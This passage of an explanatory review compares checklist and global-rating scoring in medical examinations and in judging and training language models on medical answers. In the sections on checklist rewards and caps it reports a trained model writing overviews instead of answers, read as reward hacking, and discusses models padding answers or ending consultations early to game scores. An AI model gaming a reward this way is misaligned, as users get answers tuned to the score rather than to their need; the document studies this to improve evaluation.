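All these studies could also check their predictions against a later outcome, such as survival or grades. Chatbot answers rarely have such an outcome, because nobody follows up with the person who asked. Without one, an expert's overall judgment is often the closest available standard, and nobody can show that a checklist beats it as Einhorn's formula beat the doctors. The research by Meehl and Dawes gives a good reason to ask experts about separate features and combine their answers by rule, if the features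 are known to matter, but it doesn't show that an answer with a high checklist score is good advice.

### Agreement between judges

If the parts are easier to judge than the whole, judges should agree about them more. *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 12 language models as judges of machine-written summaries and conversations. The researchers broke broad qualities such as fluency into narrower ones and wrote yes/no questions about each, such as whether all the words are spelled correctly. GPT-4o then added questions and removed redundant or irrelevant ones. The score for each quality was the proportion of its questions that a judge answered yes. For comparison, the same judges also rated each quality on a numerical scale using G-Eval, a common method.

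The checklist raised agreement between judges by an average of 0.45, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This average appears to cover several overlapping groups of judges, such as the large models and the three best ones. For all 12 judges together, agreement measured by Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.09 to 0.48 on the summaries and from 0.06 to 0.45 on the conversations. Measured by Fleiss' kappa, it rose less, from 0.19 to 0.48 and from 0.34 to 0.45. The smallest models still agreed poorly, at 0.24 and 0.17. Lee and colleagues report that the yes-or-no format does not account for the whole improvement, though judges may find it easier to agree on a yes or no than on a number.

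Jiang and colleagues attach a warning to the figure of 0.45, which they describe as raw agreement. Raw agreement is the percentage of cases in which two judges give the same verdict, and it can be high by luck. Suppose that two judges each mark a criterion as met 90% of the time without reading the answers. They will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

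Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If the two judges did read the answers and agreed on 90% of them, their kappa would be only $(0.90 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82)$, or 0.44.

The correction for chance can be large. When Norman and colleagues compared their 21 judges with people on MT-Bench, a widely used set of paired answers, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points. The average gap was about 24 points on a second benchmark and 10 on a third. The gain of 0.45 in *CheckEval* doesn't need this correction, because Krippendorff's alpha and Fleiss' kappa already account for chance, although Jiang and colleagues cite the MT-Bench result as a reason to be cautious about the paper. Their warning does apply to the 86% of checklist items on which the emergency physicians matched a panel, because that figure is raw agreement.

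Chance probably explains only part of the gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench. The judge with the highest kappa there had a raw agreement of 85% and a kappa of 0.51. For chance alone to explain that difference, chance agreement ($p_e$) would have to be about 69%, but verdicts spread evenly between the first answer, the second answer and a tie would give about 33%. The raw figures leave out pairs that people called a tie, which may account for much of the rest.

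Consistent judges can still be wrong. Two of the judges in the audit almost always repeated their verdicts, with a test-retest reliability of at least 0.95, yet strongly favoured answers in one position. Lee and colleagues therefore compared their judges' scores with people's ratings. With GPT-4o as judge, the checklist raised the correlation on summaries from 0.32 to 0.50. The correlation rose less for some judges and fell for others, including Mistral-Small, which dropped from 0.58 to 0.47 on conversations.

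*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) also found that checklists do not always improve automatic evaluation. Jiang and colleagues cite another limitation, seen in ExpertLongBench, which tests long expert-level writing in nine fields, including medicine. Models covered more than two-thirds of the checklist items on average, but their coverage was only weakly related to their accuracy. Judges could all agree that an answer addresses a topic and still miss that what it says is wrong.

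### Checklists as rewards

In training, a judge's mistakes affect what the model learns as well as its score. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared checklist rewards with other automatic rewards on general instructions, with no specifically medical test. The study used 130,000 instructions from real conversations with chatbots. For each instruction, a language model read answers of varying quality and wrote a checklist based on the ways they could fail. A judge then scored pairs of new answers from 0 to 100 on every item, with help from a computer program where code could check the item. The model was trained to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher weighted average.

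The researchers also trained the same model with two specialized reward models, and with overall scores that the judge gave without a checklist. The table compares some of the results on four tests of how well a model follows instructions. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Reward used in training | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
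| Checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |

Checklist training also raised the score on a fifth test, IFEval, and no other method improved all five. The Skywork reward model did better on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval, so the paper's title is too sweeping. The comparison with the unaided judge is the most useful here because it isolates the effect of the checklist. In one example, the unaided judge gave 100 points to both a correct Spanish translation of a greeting and a jumble of several languages. With the checklist, it gave them 95 and 0.

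The method had two problems that would matter in medicine. In early experiments, the model sometimes wrote a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, which Viswanathan and colleagues took as a sign of reward hacking. They then added a requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information. The second problem was safety. The safer of two answers got the higher checklist score only 71% of the time, compared with 93% for Skywork's scores, and the researchers say their method is no substitute for safety training.

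Gunjal and colleagues tested checklist rewards on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. In relative terms, their best checklist method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench than a reward in which the judge simply rated each answer from 1 to 10. In another experiment, they trained models on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested them on 1,000 others. For some of the rewards, the judge saw a reference answer, or a language model used one to write the checklist. The judge gave a single score in all four versions below.

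| HealthBench score (%) | No reference answer | With reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| No checklist | 23.9 | 31.7 |
| Checklist | 32.0 | 35.9 |

The checklist and the reference answer each added about 8 points alone and 12 together. So a checklist still helped when a reference answer was available, but only about half as much. Checklists written by people scored 34.8%, about the same as those a model wrote from reference answers. In the main experiment, a fixed list of general criteria did worse than lists written for each question, because general criteria miss what a particular question requires.

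A checklist also helped judges recognize bad answers. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model make a worse copy of each of 3,027 clinician-approved answers, for example by removing a safety warning or making the advice vaguer. Judges of every size picked the original more often when they had a checklist, and the smallest judges improved most. The test favoured checklists, since they are good at catching faults like a missing warning.

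The training results have a similar weakness. HealthBench is itself a checklist, so it favours models trained on checklists. GPT-4o mini also judged the answers in both training and testing. The researchers did not ask physicians which model's answers they would rather give to a patient. They found gains of up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with no checklist, but the models that made those gains were trained on science questions.

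Gunjal and colleagues also compared additive scoring with their hybrid method, in which the judge reads the whole list and gives one score. Training with either method improved on the starting model, but the hybrid gave the strongest results overall. The researchers say that additive scores are easier to interpret and control but "can be brittle", and that the weights are hard to tune.

The most successful reward was a kind of global rating by a judge that was given the checklist. Readers of Meehl and Dawes might have expected the sum to do better, particularly on HealthBench, which itself adds up points. The weights may not explain why it didn't. When the researchers removed the importance labels from the criteria, the score rose slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%, much as Dawes's work on equal weights would suggest. Perhaps a judge that sees the list and the answer together can discount an item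 that doesn't suit the case. If so, the result supports written criteria more than it supports adding them up.

### Cost and inspection

A physician needs to write the criteria for a question only once, and a judge can then apply them to any number of answers. Sixteen answers to each question in Gunjal and colleagues' medical training set would total about 320,000. Doctors would need nearly 4,900 hours to rate them individually at 55 seconds each, the median time for a pair of answers on MedArena. Developers can avoid this by training a reward model on a sample of doctors' choices, but then they have to trust the reward model to score the rest.

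Machine judging is much cheaper. Lee and colleagues paid about $66 to grade 1,600 summaries with GPT-4 Turbo, or about four cents each, and $1.30 with GPT-4o mini, or less than a tenth of a cent each. The total computing time can still be large. Viswanathan and colleagues needed about four days on eight high-end graphics processors to grade their pairs of answers, or roughly ten seconds of one processor's time per answer, partly because the judge scored every item 25 times. Scoring each item five times cut the grading time by more than half but made the results less consistent on one of the three tests they checked.

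The other practical advantage is that people can see what a checklist rewards. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, point out that separate criteria show why one answer scored higher than another, which a single reward number does not. Developers can also change a criterion if they dislike what it encourages. The drawback, in their view, is that yes/no items, though easy to add up, are coarse.

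Inspection also lets defenders partly answer the argument from tacit knowledge, because they can turn experts' reactions into criteria after the fact. Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues (2025), in *From Feedback to Checklists*, used clinicians' comments on AI-generated notes from about 22,000 patient visits. A language model turned the comments into possible questions, and the researchers kept 25 that covered the clinicians' complaints well and could be applied by a machine judge. In 109 pairs of notes that experts had compared, the preferred notes scored significantly higher on this checklist. A checklist that a model wrote without the comments showed no significant difference.

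The checklist built from clinicians' comments also gave lower scores to notes with repeated or irrelevant sentences, so checklists do not have to reward padding. Most of the researchers work at Abridge, a company that makes software for writing clinical notes. Their method can only capture complaints that clinicians could put into words.

Scoring criteria separately can also reveal faults in the judge. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three language models applied a set of criteria to chatbots' replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Their majority verdict agreed well with a human consensus (kappa of .74), but agreement on individual criteria ranged from .97 for "No Referral" to .34 for "Embellishes". A single overall score would have hidden this difference. A developer who knows which criterion is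 weak can rewrite it, ask a person to judge it or leave it out of the reward.

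## The case for redesigned checklists

A developer who can see what a checklist rewards can also redesign it. People who hold the third view blame experienced doctors' low scores on the usual checklist, which is long and gives every item about the same credit. They think experts can put much of their judgment into a list if they decide beforehand which few items a case depends on and how many points an answer should lose for missing one of them.

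### Shorter lists of better items

*Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists* (Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues, 2014) compared long and short checklists for the same examination. Faculty at four Chicago-area medical schools developed six standardized-patient cases, each with a checklist of about 20 items. Four clinicians then picked out the clinically discriminating items for each case. The researchers compared 155 fourth-year students' scores on the full lists with their scores on the selected items alone.

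| Evidence | Long checklist | Short checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the standardized patients' scoring (kappa) | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Link between success on one item and success overall | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Internal consistency | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Standard error of measurement | 8.87 | 8.05 |
| Generalizability | 0.504 | 0.533 |

The short checklists did better on every row. The most surprising result is the rise in internal consistency, or how strongly the items on a test correlate, because shortening a test normally lowers it. If the clinicians had kept half the items, the Spearman–Brown formula would predict a fall from 0.80 to 0.67. Yudkowsky and colleagues conclude that students can perform thoroughness items without thinking, so awarding points for these items adds variation unrelated to clinical reasoning. This is plausible, although checklists don't record why students did what they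 did.

The two sets of items did not differ significantly in relevance ratings, difficulty or pass marks. So experts would probably not have arrived at the short lists by asking only whether each item was relevant. They had to ask which diagnosis each item would help to rule out.

The better items did much less to improve generalizability, which is how well the scores would carry over to other cases. If the table's figures are for the whole six-case examination, reaching a generalizability of 0.8 would take about 24 cases with the long lists and 21 with the short ones.

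The experiment also included only students, so it doesn't show whether short lists would score experienced doctors higher than students. And a list chosen purely to separate diagnoses could lose its safety items. In the earlier example of the woman who might have depression or bipolar disorder, such a list would probably omit the question about suicidal thoughts.

### Credit only for the critical steps

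Key-feature scoring accounts for safety because it covers decisions about tests and treatment as well as diagnosis. The Medical Council of Canada added it to its qualifying examination in 1992 to replace patient management problems, the paper simulations on which experts had scored below candidates of intermediate expertise. *Guidelines for the Development of Key Feature Problems & Test Cases* (2012), the council's manual for question writers, defines a key feature as a critical step in resolving a problem, a step where candidates are likely to make mistakes, or a difficult aspect of handling the problem in practice. Most cases have two or three key features. In a case of knee pain, the only one might be to consider an infected joint, because new doctors are most likely to miss that diagnosis. The candidate would get no points for listing other possible causes, however sensible.

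The manual works through the case of a woman who is 31 weeks pregnant and has had heavy, painless vaginal bleeding. It has four key features, each worth one point:

- name placenta previa, in which the placenta lies low in the womb, as the leading diagnosis
- avoid a pelvic examination, which could cause fatal bleeding
- avoid sending her home
- order a pelvic ultrasound

For the last three, candidates choose from 16 steps and may select as many as they think appropriate. They do not know that choosing more than six scores zero on all three. A candidate who names the right diagnosis but orders the ultrasound along with six other tests therefore gets only 0.25 for the case. A thoroughness checklist would give that candidate credit for every sensible test on the list.

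The manual also allows "killer" responses, dangerous choices that reduce the score for a key feature to zero whatever else the candidate selects for it. But the case score is the average of the key-feature scores, so a candidate who makes the right diagnosis, orders the ultrasound and keeps the woman in hospital, but also performs the pelvic examination, still scores 0.75, even though the examination might have killed her. Key-feature scoring removes the trivial items that usually offset a serious mistake, but other important items can still offset it.

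Experts seem to agree fairly well on what the key features are. The manual cites a 1995 study in which the directors of clinical training at Canadian medical schools endorsed 92% of the key features that the council's committee chose. When they saw only the problem, the patient's age and the clinical situation, they came up with 94% of the committee's key features themselves. Experts who had tried to assign credits in patient management problems agreed less, perhaps because it is harder to agree on the value of every possible action than on the two or three decisions that matter most.

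Key-feature cases are also short, so the council could fit 30 to 40 into a half-day examination, compared with 10 to 12 patient management problems. Even so, 32 cases gave a reliability of only about 0.70. *Constructing validity evidence from a pilot key-features assessment of clinical decision-making* reports an internal consistency of 0.82 from just 11 cases, but they covered a narrower field, the diagnosis of cerebral palsy.

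The manual also calls the format the best predictor of future complaints, citing work by Tamblyn and colleagues. If so, key-feature scores have a link to later practice that checklist scores for chatbots mostly lack. However, the council no longer uses the format in this examination, which has been entirely multiple-choice since April 2025, according to iatroX's *What MCQ banks cannot prepare you for in MCCQE Part I*.

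### What weights change

Examiners can keep minor items and give them fewer points instead of dropping them. The Canadian manual advises against spending much effort on weighting, because unequal weights had not made scores more reliable. That fits Dawes's argument that most sensible sets of weights produce nearly the same ranking.

Homer, Fuller and Hallam (2020), in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, accept that weights barely affect a whole group's results but argue that they matter to individuals near the pass mark. They rescored the results of about 270 final-year medical students at 13 stations using a simpler points scheme. The original scheme gave up to 4 points for exploring the strain on a patient's carer and 2 for adequate hand hygiene, while the simpler one gave 1 point for each.

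The pass rate was 88.9% with the original points and 89.7% with the simple ones. Eight students, or 3%, got a different result. Five of them passed only under the simple scheme and three only under the original one. Homer and colleagues estimate that these eight made up about 30% of the borderline group, which they assumed to be a tenth of the class. (Students below the standard had to take another 12 stations, so the decision was not yet final.)

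The choice of points changed the result for 30% of borderline students, but that doesn't show which choice is fairer. The best evidence for the original points is that they brought checklist scores slightly closer to the examiners' global grades. The median shared variance was 0.53 with the original points and 0.51 with the simple scheme, and reliability was 0.69 and 0.68. The simple scheme also removed partial credit. A student who explored the carer's strain adequately but not well got 2 points out of 4 under the original scheme and none under the simple one, so some of the eight changes may have had little to do with the relative importance of items.

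### Importance and harm in models' answers

HealthBench applies some of the same ideas to language models by using weights and negative points. *ClinConsensus* weights the 30 criteria for each case equally. It acknowledges that this does not capture how serious different errors are, and leaves weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

*ResidencyRL* (2026), which trains models in simulated consultations, labels each criterion as critical, important or nice-to-have and gives a reason for including it. For a patient with signs of a widespread fungal infection, asking about travel is critical because different fungi live in different regions. This question is a discriminating item in Yudkowsky's sense. *CLR-voyance* (2026), which deals with decisions about inpatients, deducts points for unjustified confidence in a diagnosis and for aggressive treatment that the evidence doesn't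 support. Penalties like these let a checklist reward restraint, which a list of only things to include can't do.

Penalties for mistakes also create a new loophole, because a model can avoid them by saying very little. A model could do this by ending the consultation early, so *ResidencyRL* gives a fixed default score on every criterion when a conversation is cut short.

Weights and penalties still let strong performance on some criteria make up for failure on others, because they all go into one sum. A cap, sometimes called a gate, prevents this by limiting the total score of any answer that misses a critical criterion. Some medical schools apply a similar rule across exam stations. Homer and colleagues mention examinations in which candidates must pass a minimum number of stations as well as reach the overall mark, so that excellent work at some stations can't make up for failing too many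 others.

In their review of clinical scoring methods, Jiang and colleagues recommend caps for models' answers too. They would sort the facts relevant to a case into required, optional and prohibited items, and cap the score of any answer that omits a safety-critical item. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) describes their own instrument, which flags safety-critical errors instead of capping the score. Raters score an answer from 1 to 5 in seven areas and separately flag any error on a list drawn up before they saw the answers. A flag is enough for a person reading the results, but a developer training a model on them would have to turn it into a cap or a penalty, because the reward is a single number. Nobody has yet tested the instrument's reliability, validity or usefulness to clinicians.

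### Which criteria models miss

*A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) provides the most striking evidence that the importance of criteria needs separate attention. Practising clinicians wrote five difficult scenarios, including a cardiac arrest during brain surgery and a ruptured aorta at a hospital with no vascular surgeon. The 184 criteria were drawn from the clinicians' ideal answers and weighted from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). Experts then judged the answers of three leading models.

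| Weight | Number of criteria | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT 5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (trivial) | 10 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 44 | 27.3% | 34.1% | 45.5% |
| 4 | 21 | 23.8% | 38.1% | 38.1% |
| 5 (critical) | 108 | 32.4% | 32.4% | 41.7% |

The models met 80 to 90% of the trivial criteria but only 32.4 to 41.7% of the critical ones, which Ismail and colleagues call an inversion of clinical priority. Of the 108 critical criteria, 55 were not met by any model.

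The models did well on 11 minor criteria and badly on everything else, but they did no worse on critical criteria than on those of weight 3 or 4, so "inversion" is too strong a word for these results. One scenario, about a woman with pre-eclampsia, asthma and twins, accounts for 33 of the 55 critical criteria that every model missed. Without it, Gemini and GPT would have met between 43 and 50% of the critical criteria and Claude between 57 and 64%.

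The selection of scenarios also lowered the figures. Ismail and colleagues kept a scenario only if the three models' average weighted score was below 0.60. Critical criteria carry about 70% of the points, so this rule favoured scenarios in which the models had missed many of those criteria.

Weighting the criteria made little difference to the totals. With all 184 criteria pooled, Claude met 45% of them by simple count and earned 43% of the weighted points. The figures were 36% and 34% for GPT and 33% and 31% for Gemini, so the models' order stayed the same. The missed critical items show up in the breakdown by weight, but hardly at all in the weighted score.

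One of those items concerned the patient with the ruptured aorta. The clinicians wanted a clear instruction not to attempt resuscitation if his heart stopped during the transfer, and no model gave one. Because its author had thought of this situation, the checklist could reward knowing when to do nothing, which advocates of global judgment say checklists can't do. Ismail and colleagues go further and argue that an overall rating would have missed such failures because all the answers read fluently, but this is a guess, since they did not collect overall ratings.

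### The chest-pain answers with a cap

In the chest-pain example, the long answer that never mentioned an ambulance beat the short one by 0.60 to 0.40. Suppose that the physician now makes the emergency instruction a gate. If $C$ is the set of critical criteria, the new score is

$$S_{\text{cap}} = S \times \prod_{j \in C} z_j$$

The product is 1 if the answer meets every critical criterion and 0 if it misses any. The short answer still scores 0.40, but the long one drops to 0, so the short answer now ranks higher.

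A 10-point penalty for failing to send him to emergency care also reversed the order, but only for that list. The table shows what happens if the physician adds minor criteria worth another 20 points and the long answer meets them all.

| Checklist | Answer | Sum only | Sum with penalty | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | Short | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Original list | Long | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
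| 20 more minor points | Short | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 20 more minor points | Long | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0 |

With the longer list, the dangerous answer wins again despite the penalty. The cap holds however many minor criteria there are.

A cap also changes what training rewards, though less completely. In the earlier calculation, a stock paragraph of lifestyle advice added 0.12 to the model's average reward, while recognizing the emergency 70% of the time instead of 60% added only 0.04. With the cap, the advice earns points only when the model also recognizes the emergency, so it adds about 0.07. The same improvement in recognition now adds between 0.04 and 0.09, depending on how many of the other points the model already collects. The cap raises the reward for clinical skill relative to padding, but the model still gains from padding.

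A cap also doesn't stop a model from putting the instruction in the last line of a long answer. The physician would have to require the instruction to come first, or copy the Canadian examiners and penalize answers that include too much.

### Choosing what counts as critical

A cap works only if someone has identified the critical items and kept them few. The clinicians in Ismail and colleagues' study gave the top weight to 59% of their criteria. Each of the five scenarios had at least two top-weighted criteria that no model met. If missing any one of these set the score to zero, all three models would score zero on every scenario, and nobody could tell from the scores which was best.

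Zeros are also a problem in training. Gunjal and colleagues' method compares 16 answers to the same question, so the model learns nothing when all 16 get the same score. A model that recognized the emergency only 2% of the time would miss it in all 16 answers about 72% of the time. A developer might therefore start with a penalty or a partial cap and introduce the zero once the model sometimes gets the critical item right.

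A gate also makes the judge's mistakes affect the score more. If the judge overlooks the emergency instruction in a perfect answer, the score drops from 1.0 to 0.60 under additive scoring and to 0 with the cap. In Ismail and colleagues' study, three language models agreed with the experts on 92.8 to 94.6% of verdicts. If the models marked as many criteria met as the experts did, kappa was roughly 0.85 to 0.88, which is high. But the researchers asked the expert to reconsider a verdict whenever at least two of the three models disagreed with it, which may have raised the agreement.

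Experts may also find it harder to identify the critical items for chatbot questions than for examination questions. The Canadian manual tells question writers to use mainly typical cases and to fix the patient's age, the setting and the candidate's level of training first, because changing any of these can change the key features. People who write to a chatbot often leave such details out. *CLR-voyance* used criteria written by a language model that had access to what later happened to the patient. A few criteria quoted those later events, so a sensible answer based on what was known at the time could lose points. The researchers used clinicians' corrections to tighten the model's instructions.

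Key features also depend on where candidates tend to go wrong. The Canadian committee could draw on its members' experience of new doctors, but models make different mistakes. In the pre-eclampsia scenario, the clinicians wanted answers to say that asthma is a relative reason to avoid the drug labetalol, one to weigh against its benefits. All three models treated it as an absolute reason. Their answers would still have met a criterion that required only a warning about asthma.

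## Whether the examination finding holds and applies to written answers

All three positions start from the low checklist scores of experienced doctors. The evidence for those scores in live examinations comes mainly from one experiment with two psychiatry stations. Later studies made similar comparisons in other specialties, and most found checklists better at detecting expertise than that experiment suggests. Applying the result to language models raises a separate problem, because the doctors and students were interviewing patients under a time limit, while a model usually just writes a reply.

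### Four years of residency

In 2019, Wood and Pugh re-examined what they call the doctrine that rating scales, unlike checklists, detect growing expertise. They used an OSCE for internal medicine residents in their first four years after medical school. It was held three times, with nine stations each time, and each resident received both checklist scores and ratings.

Only one of the 27 stations had ratings that rose with training but checklist scores that did not. At 13 stations, the two rose equally. At the other 13, scores must have stayed flat on both measures, risen by different amounts or risen only on the checklist. A station where neither score rises is no evidence for either method. Wood and Pugh conclude that checklists were as sensitive as ratings at most stations, and that examiners should choose between them based on the examination's purpose.

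The examination may have favored the checklists because it was a progress test, in which first-year residents face the same tasks as fourth-years and the content suits someone who has finished training. First-years presumably could not yet do some of the items on the checklists, which left room for scores to rise with training. Scores have much less room to rise on a checklist of routine questions that every student has memorized.

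The study also included no practising doctors, whereas the physicians who scored worst in the psychiatric interviews had finished their training. Both results would be consistent with checklist scores rising during residency and falling later, as doctors learn what they can safely leave out. Scores on the old patient management problems followed a similar pattern.

*Assessment of patient management skills and clinical skills of practising doctors* adds a little evidence about the later part of that curve. It reports a negative correlation between doctors' experience and their checklist scores with standardized patients, but scores did not differ significantly between participants of varying experience, so this is weak support. The doctors also seemed to spend longer on counselling cases than on cases of acute or chronic illness, while students spent about the same time on each. If the doctors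 were deciding how long each patient needed, they would lose points for it on a checklist that assumes a full interview.

Family physicians' low scores could reflect unfamiliarity with OSCEs as much as efficient interviewing. Residents have sat many of these examinations and know what examiners expect, while a family physician may not have taken one for years, or ever.

### Forty-five studies of simulated care

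The largest body of evidence is *A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales* (Ilgen, Ma and colleagues, 2015). It covers 45 studies, with 1,819 trainees, that used both methods to assess the same skill on mannequins, virtual-reality simulators and similar equipment. The checklists averaged 19 yes-or-no items, and the global scales averaged six broader ones.

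Raters agreed about equally well with either method, with a pooled inter-rater reliability of 0.81 for checklists and 0.78 for global ratings. Global ratings were more consistent from station to station, at 0.80 compared with 0.69. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a checklist examination would need about 1.8 times as many stations to reach 0.80. However, nearly all the studies with several stations used the same global scale throughout but a new checklist for each task. Ilgen and colleagues suggest that growing familiarity with the scale could have made the global ratings more consistent.

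Checklist scores and global ratings correlated at 0.76, so each accounted for about 58% of the variation in the other. In 39 of the 45 studies, the same person completed both, which may have raised the correlation.

In most studies, checklists and global ratings separated trainees at different levels of expertise about equally well. When one did better, it was usually the global rating. This fits the Regehr group's results with surgical residents. A complete reversal seems unusual, at least in this kind of test.

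That qualification matters because, as Sherbino notes in *#KeyLIMEPodcast 86*, the review left out standardized patients. Of the 45 studies, 44 tested technical skills and only three tested other skills, such as communication or leadership. Ilgen and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to cognitive tasks. The review is therefore good evidence against a general claim that checklists miss expertise, but weak evidence about diagnostic interviews and even weaker evidence about written medical advice.

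### A short list that did badly

Family-practice residents in the Netherlands must pass a two-week emergency course before they can work in an emergency department. Each resident manages one simulated emergency for 15 minutes while a rater watches. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues (2014) analysed the results of 144 residents. The checklist had 8 to 11 critical decisions, such as recognizing an obstructed airway, and the rater marked whether each was correct and whether it was timely. The rater also gave the whole performance a mark out of 10.

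Eight raters later scored videos of 22 of the residents. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.30 on whether the decisions were correct and 0.39 on whether they were timely, compared with 0.50 on the overall mark. The researchers estimate that reliable scores would take 13 raters for correctness, five for timeliness and four for the overall mark. The raters included surgeons, anaesthetists and emergency physicians, who told the researchers that they disagreed about which items were relevant.

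Dankbaar and colleagues conclude that global scales should replace checklists. Their results also weaken the case for redesigning checklists, because the one they tested was already short and limited to critical decisions. But that checklist correlated at only 0.19 with the overall mark, far below the 0.76 in the review. The averages for the four cases help explain the difference.

| Case | Residents | Checklist items correct and timely | Overall mark (out of 10) |
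|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 44 | 92% | 7.44 |
| Stroke | 26 | 93% | 6.87 |
| Shock from bleeding | 36 | 40% | 7.44 |
| Burns | 38 | 96% | 7.47 |

Residents with the bleeding patient met less than half of the checklist items but got the same average overall mark as those with the diabetic patient. The published averages and standard deviations imply that more than 60% of the variation in checklist scores came from differences between cases, which hardly affected the overall marks. Removing those differences roughly doubles the correlation, but only to between 0.35 and 0.4, which is still low. On the other three cases, nearly everyone met nearly every item, so the checklist could hardly distinguish good residents from weak ones. All the videos came from two of these three cases, which may be one reason the raters agreed so poorly.

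The bleeding case could support either checklists or overall judgment, and the scores alone don't show which. The checklist may have required too much of residents who were managing the patient well. Or the raters may have given good overall marks to residents who had missed most of the critical decisions, in which case the checklist scores were right.

The residents were all in their second year, so the study could not test whether either method detects growing expertise. *Comparison of checklist and anchored global rating instruments* studied trainees at different levels in simulated pediatric emergencies, so it could test this. Scores on both instruments rose slightly with training, and agreement between raters was above 0.9 for both. Emergency checklists can evidently be very reliable or very unreliable, depending on how they are written and how the raters prepare.

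### What the items ask for

In *What Does an OSCE Checklist Measure?*, Chumley suggests a distinction that explains many of these differences. Checklists are ideal for skills whose steps should be done the same way every time, such as starting an intravenous line or preparing an aircraft for take-off. A diagnostic interview has no single best order, and experts differ greatly in what they ask. According to Chumley, a panel writing a checklist therefore keeps only the items everyone agrees on. Many of these are general questions that a student can ask without knowing anything about the disease, such as when the symptoms started or what medicines the patient takes.

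*Details acquired from medical history and patients' experience of empathy* cites research showing that experts, in their own practice, do not complete all the items they have defined as important. An experienced doctor could therefore lose points on a checklist that its equally experienced writers would not complete either.

Studies of procedures fit Chumley's distinction well. In *Comparison of a dichotomous versus trichotomous checklist for neonatal intubation*, a yes-or-no checklist separated clinicians with different amounts of experience at putting a breathing tube into a newborn. Raters also used the checklist to score three scripted videos out of 18. The novice performance averaged 4.9, the competent one 5.6 and the expert one 14.3.

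In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, Nielsen, Gotzsche and Eika (2013) asked 15 interns, 15 cardiology residents and 15 consultants (practising specialists) to perform a heart ultrasound on the same healthy man. An expert who did not know who had made each scan gave it an overall rating, then used a checklist to grade features of every required image from 1 to 5, with 0 for anything missing. The median checklist scores, out of 440, were 110 for interns, 264 for residents and 307 for consultants. The checklist scores and overall ratings correlated almost equally well with seniority (0.74 and 0.76).

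The consultants were also the fastest, with a median of 17 minutes compared with 35 for the interns. Working quickly did not lower their scores because the checklist measured the quality of each image. Every participant also had the official list of required images at hand, so an expert had no reason to leave one out. The interns had received only three hours of practical training, so the large gap between them and everyone else is unsurprising, but the consultants also scored significantly higher than the residents.

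Unlike the psychiatric interviews, this study graded quality and told candidates what to include. It also tested a different skill, so it can't show which difference explains why the experts scored highest. The intubation results suggest that grading quality is not essential, since yes-or-no items worked there too.

Chumley's distinction is not a complete explanation. *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* covers 20 stations taken by students in the same year. The share of variation common to checklists and global ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.87. Three history-taking stations had some of the lowest figures, at 0.40, 0.44 and 0.45, but another reached 0.85. The lowest figure came from a physical examination station where the average score was 98%, and a checklist that easy will agree poorly with examiners' judgments whatever skill it covers.

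None of these studies varied the candidates, the task and the type of item separately. A decisive experiment would put students, residents and practising doctors through a wide range of stations and score all of them both on routine items and on discriminating ones. The evidence so far supports the fairly narrow conclusion that lists of routine yes-or-no questions can give experienced doctors low scores in diagnostic interviews, but that checklists can detect expertise well in many other tasks.

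### From interviews to written answers

Even the narrow conclusion is about gathering information. An expert can skip a question that the patient's earlier answers have made unnecessary. A model replying to a written question mostly gives information, and being able to diagnose with fewer questions does not mean that the patient needs less information.

If an experienced doctor sees that a woman with a headache is alert, moves her neck freely and has no rash, the doctor may dismiss meningitis without mentioning it. A chatbot can't see any of this, so its reply should probably include the warning signs that would make the headache an emergency. A criterion for those signs might therefore be a better test of the chatbot's answer than of the doctor's interview. The comparison with examinations is closer when a model has to question the patient, as in the simulated consultations that some developers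 use for training.

Time limits are another difference between examinations and written answers. If each item on a 20-item checklist takes 30 seconds, a candidate in a seven-minute station can complete only 14. A pointless question leaves less time for useful ones, so the time limit is a crude check on padding. A model could cover all 20 items in a single 800-word reply, at 40 words each. The reader would need several minutes to read it, but the model would lose no points unless the scoring deducts for length.

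The existing deductions for length may be too small to replace an examination's time limit. In the chest-pain example, lifestyle advice was worth 12% of the points. At HealthBench Professional's rate of deduction, adding the advice would raise the score unless it exceeded about 4,100 characters. At the higher rate for the hard subset of the original HealthBench, the limit would be about 1,500 characters, which is still more than enough for a stock paragraph.

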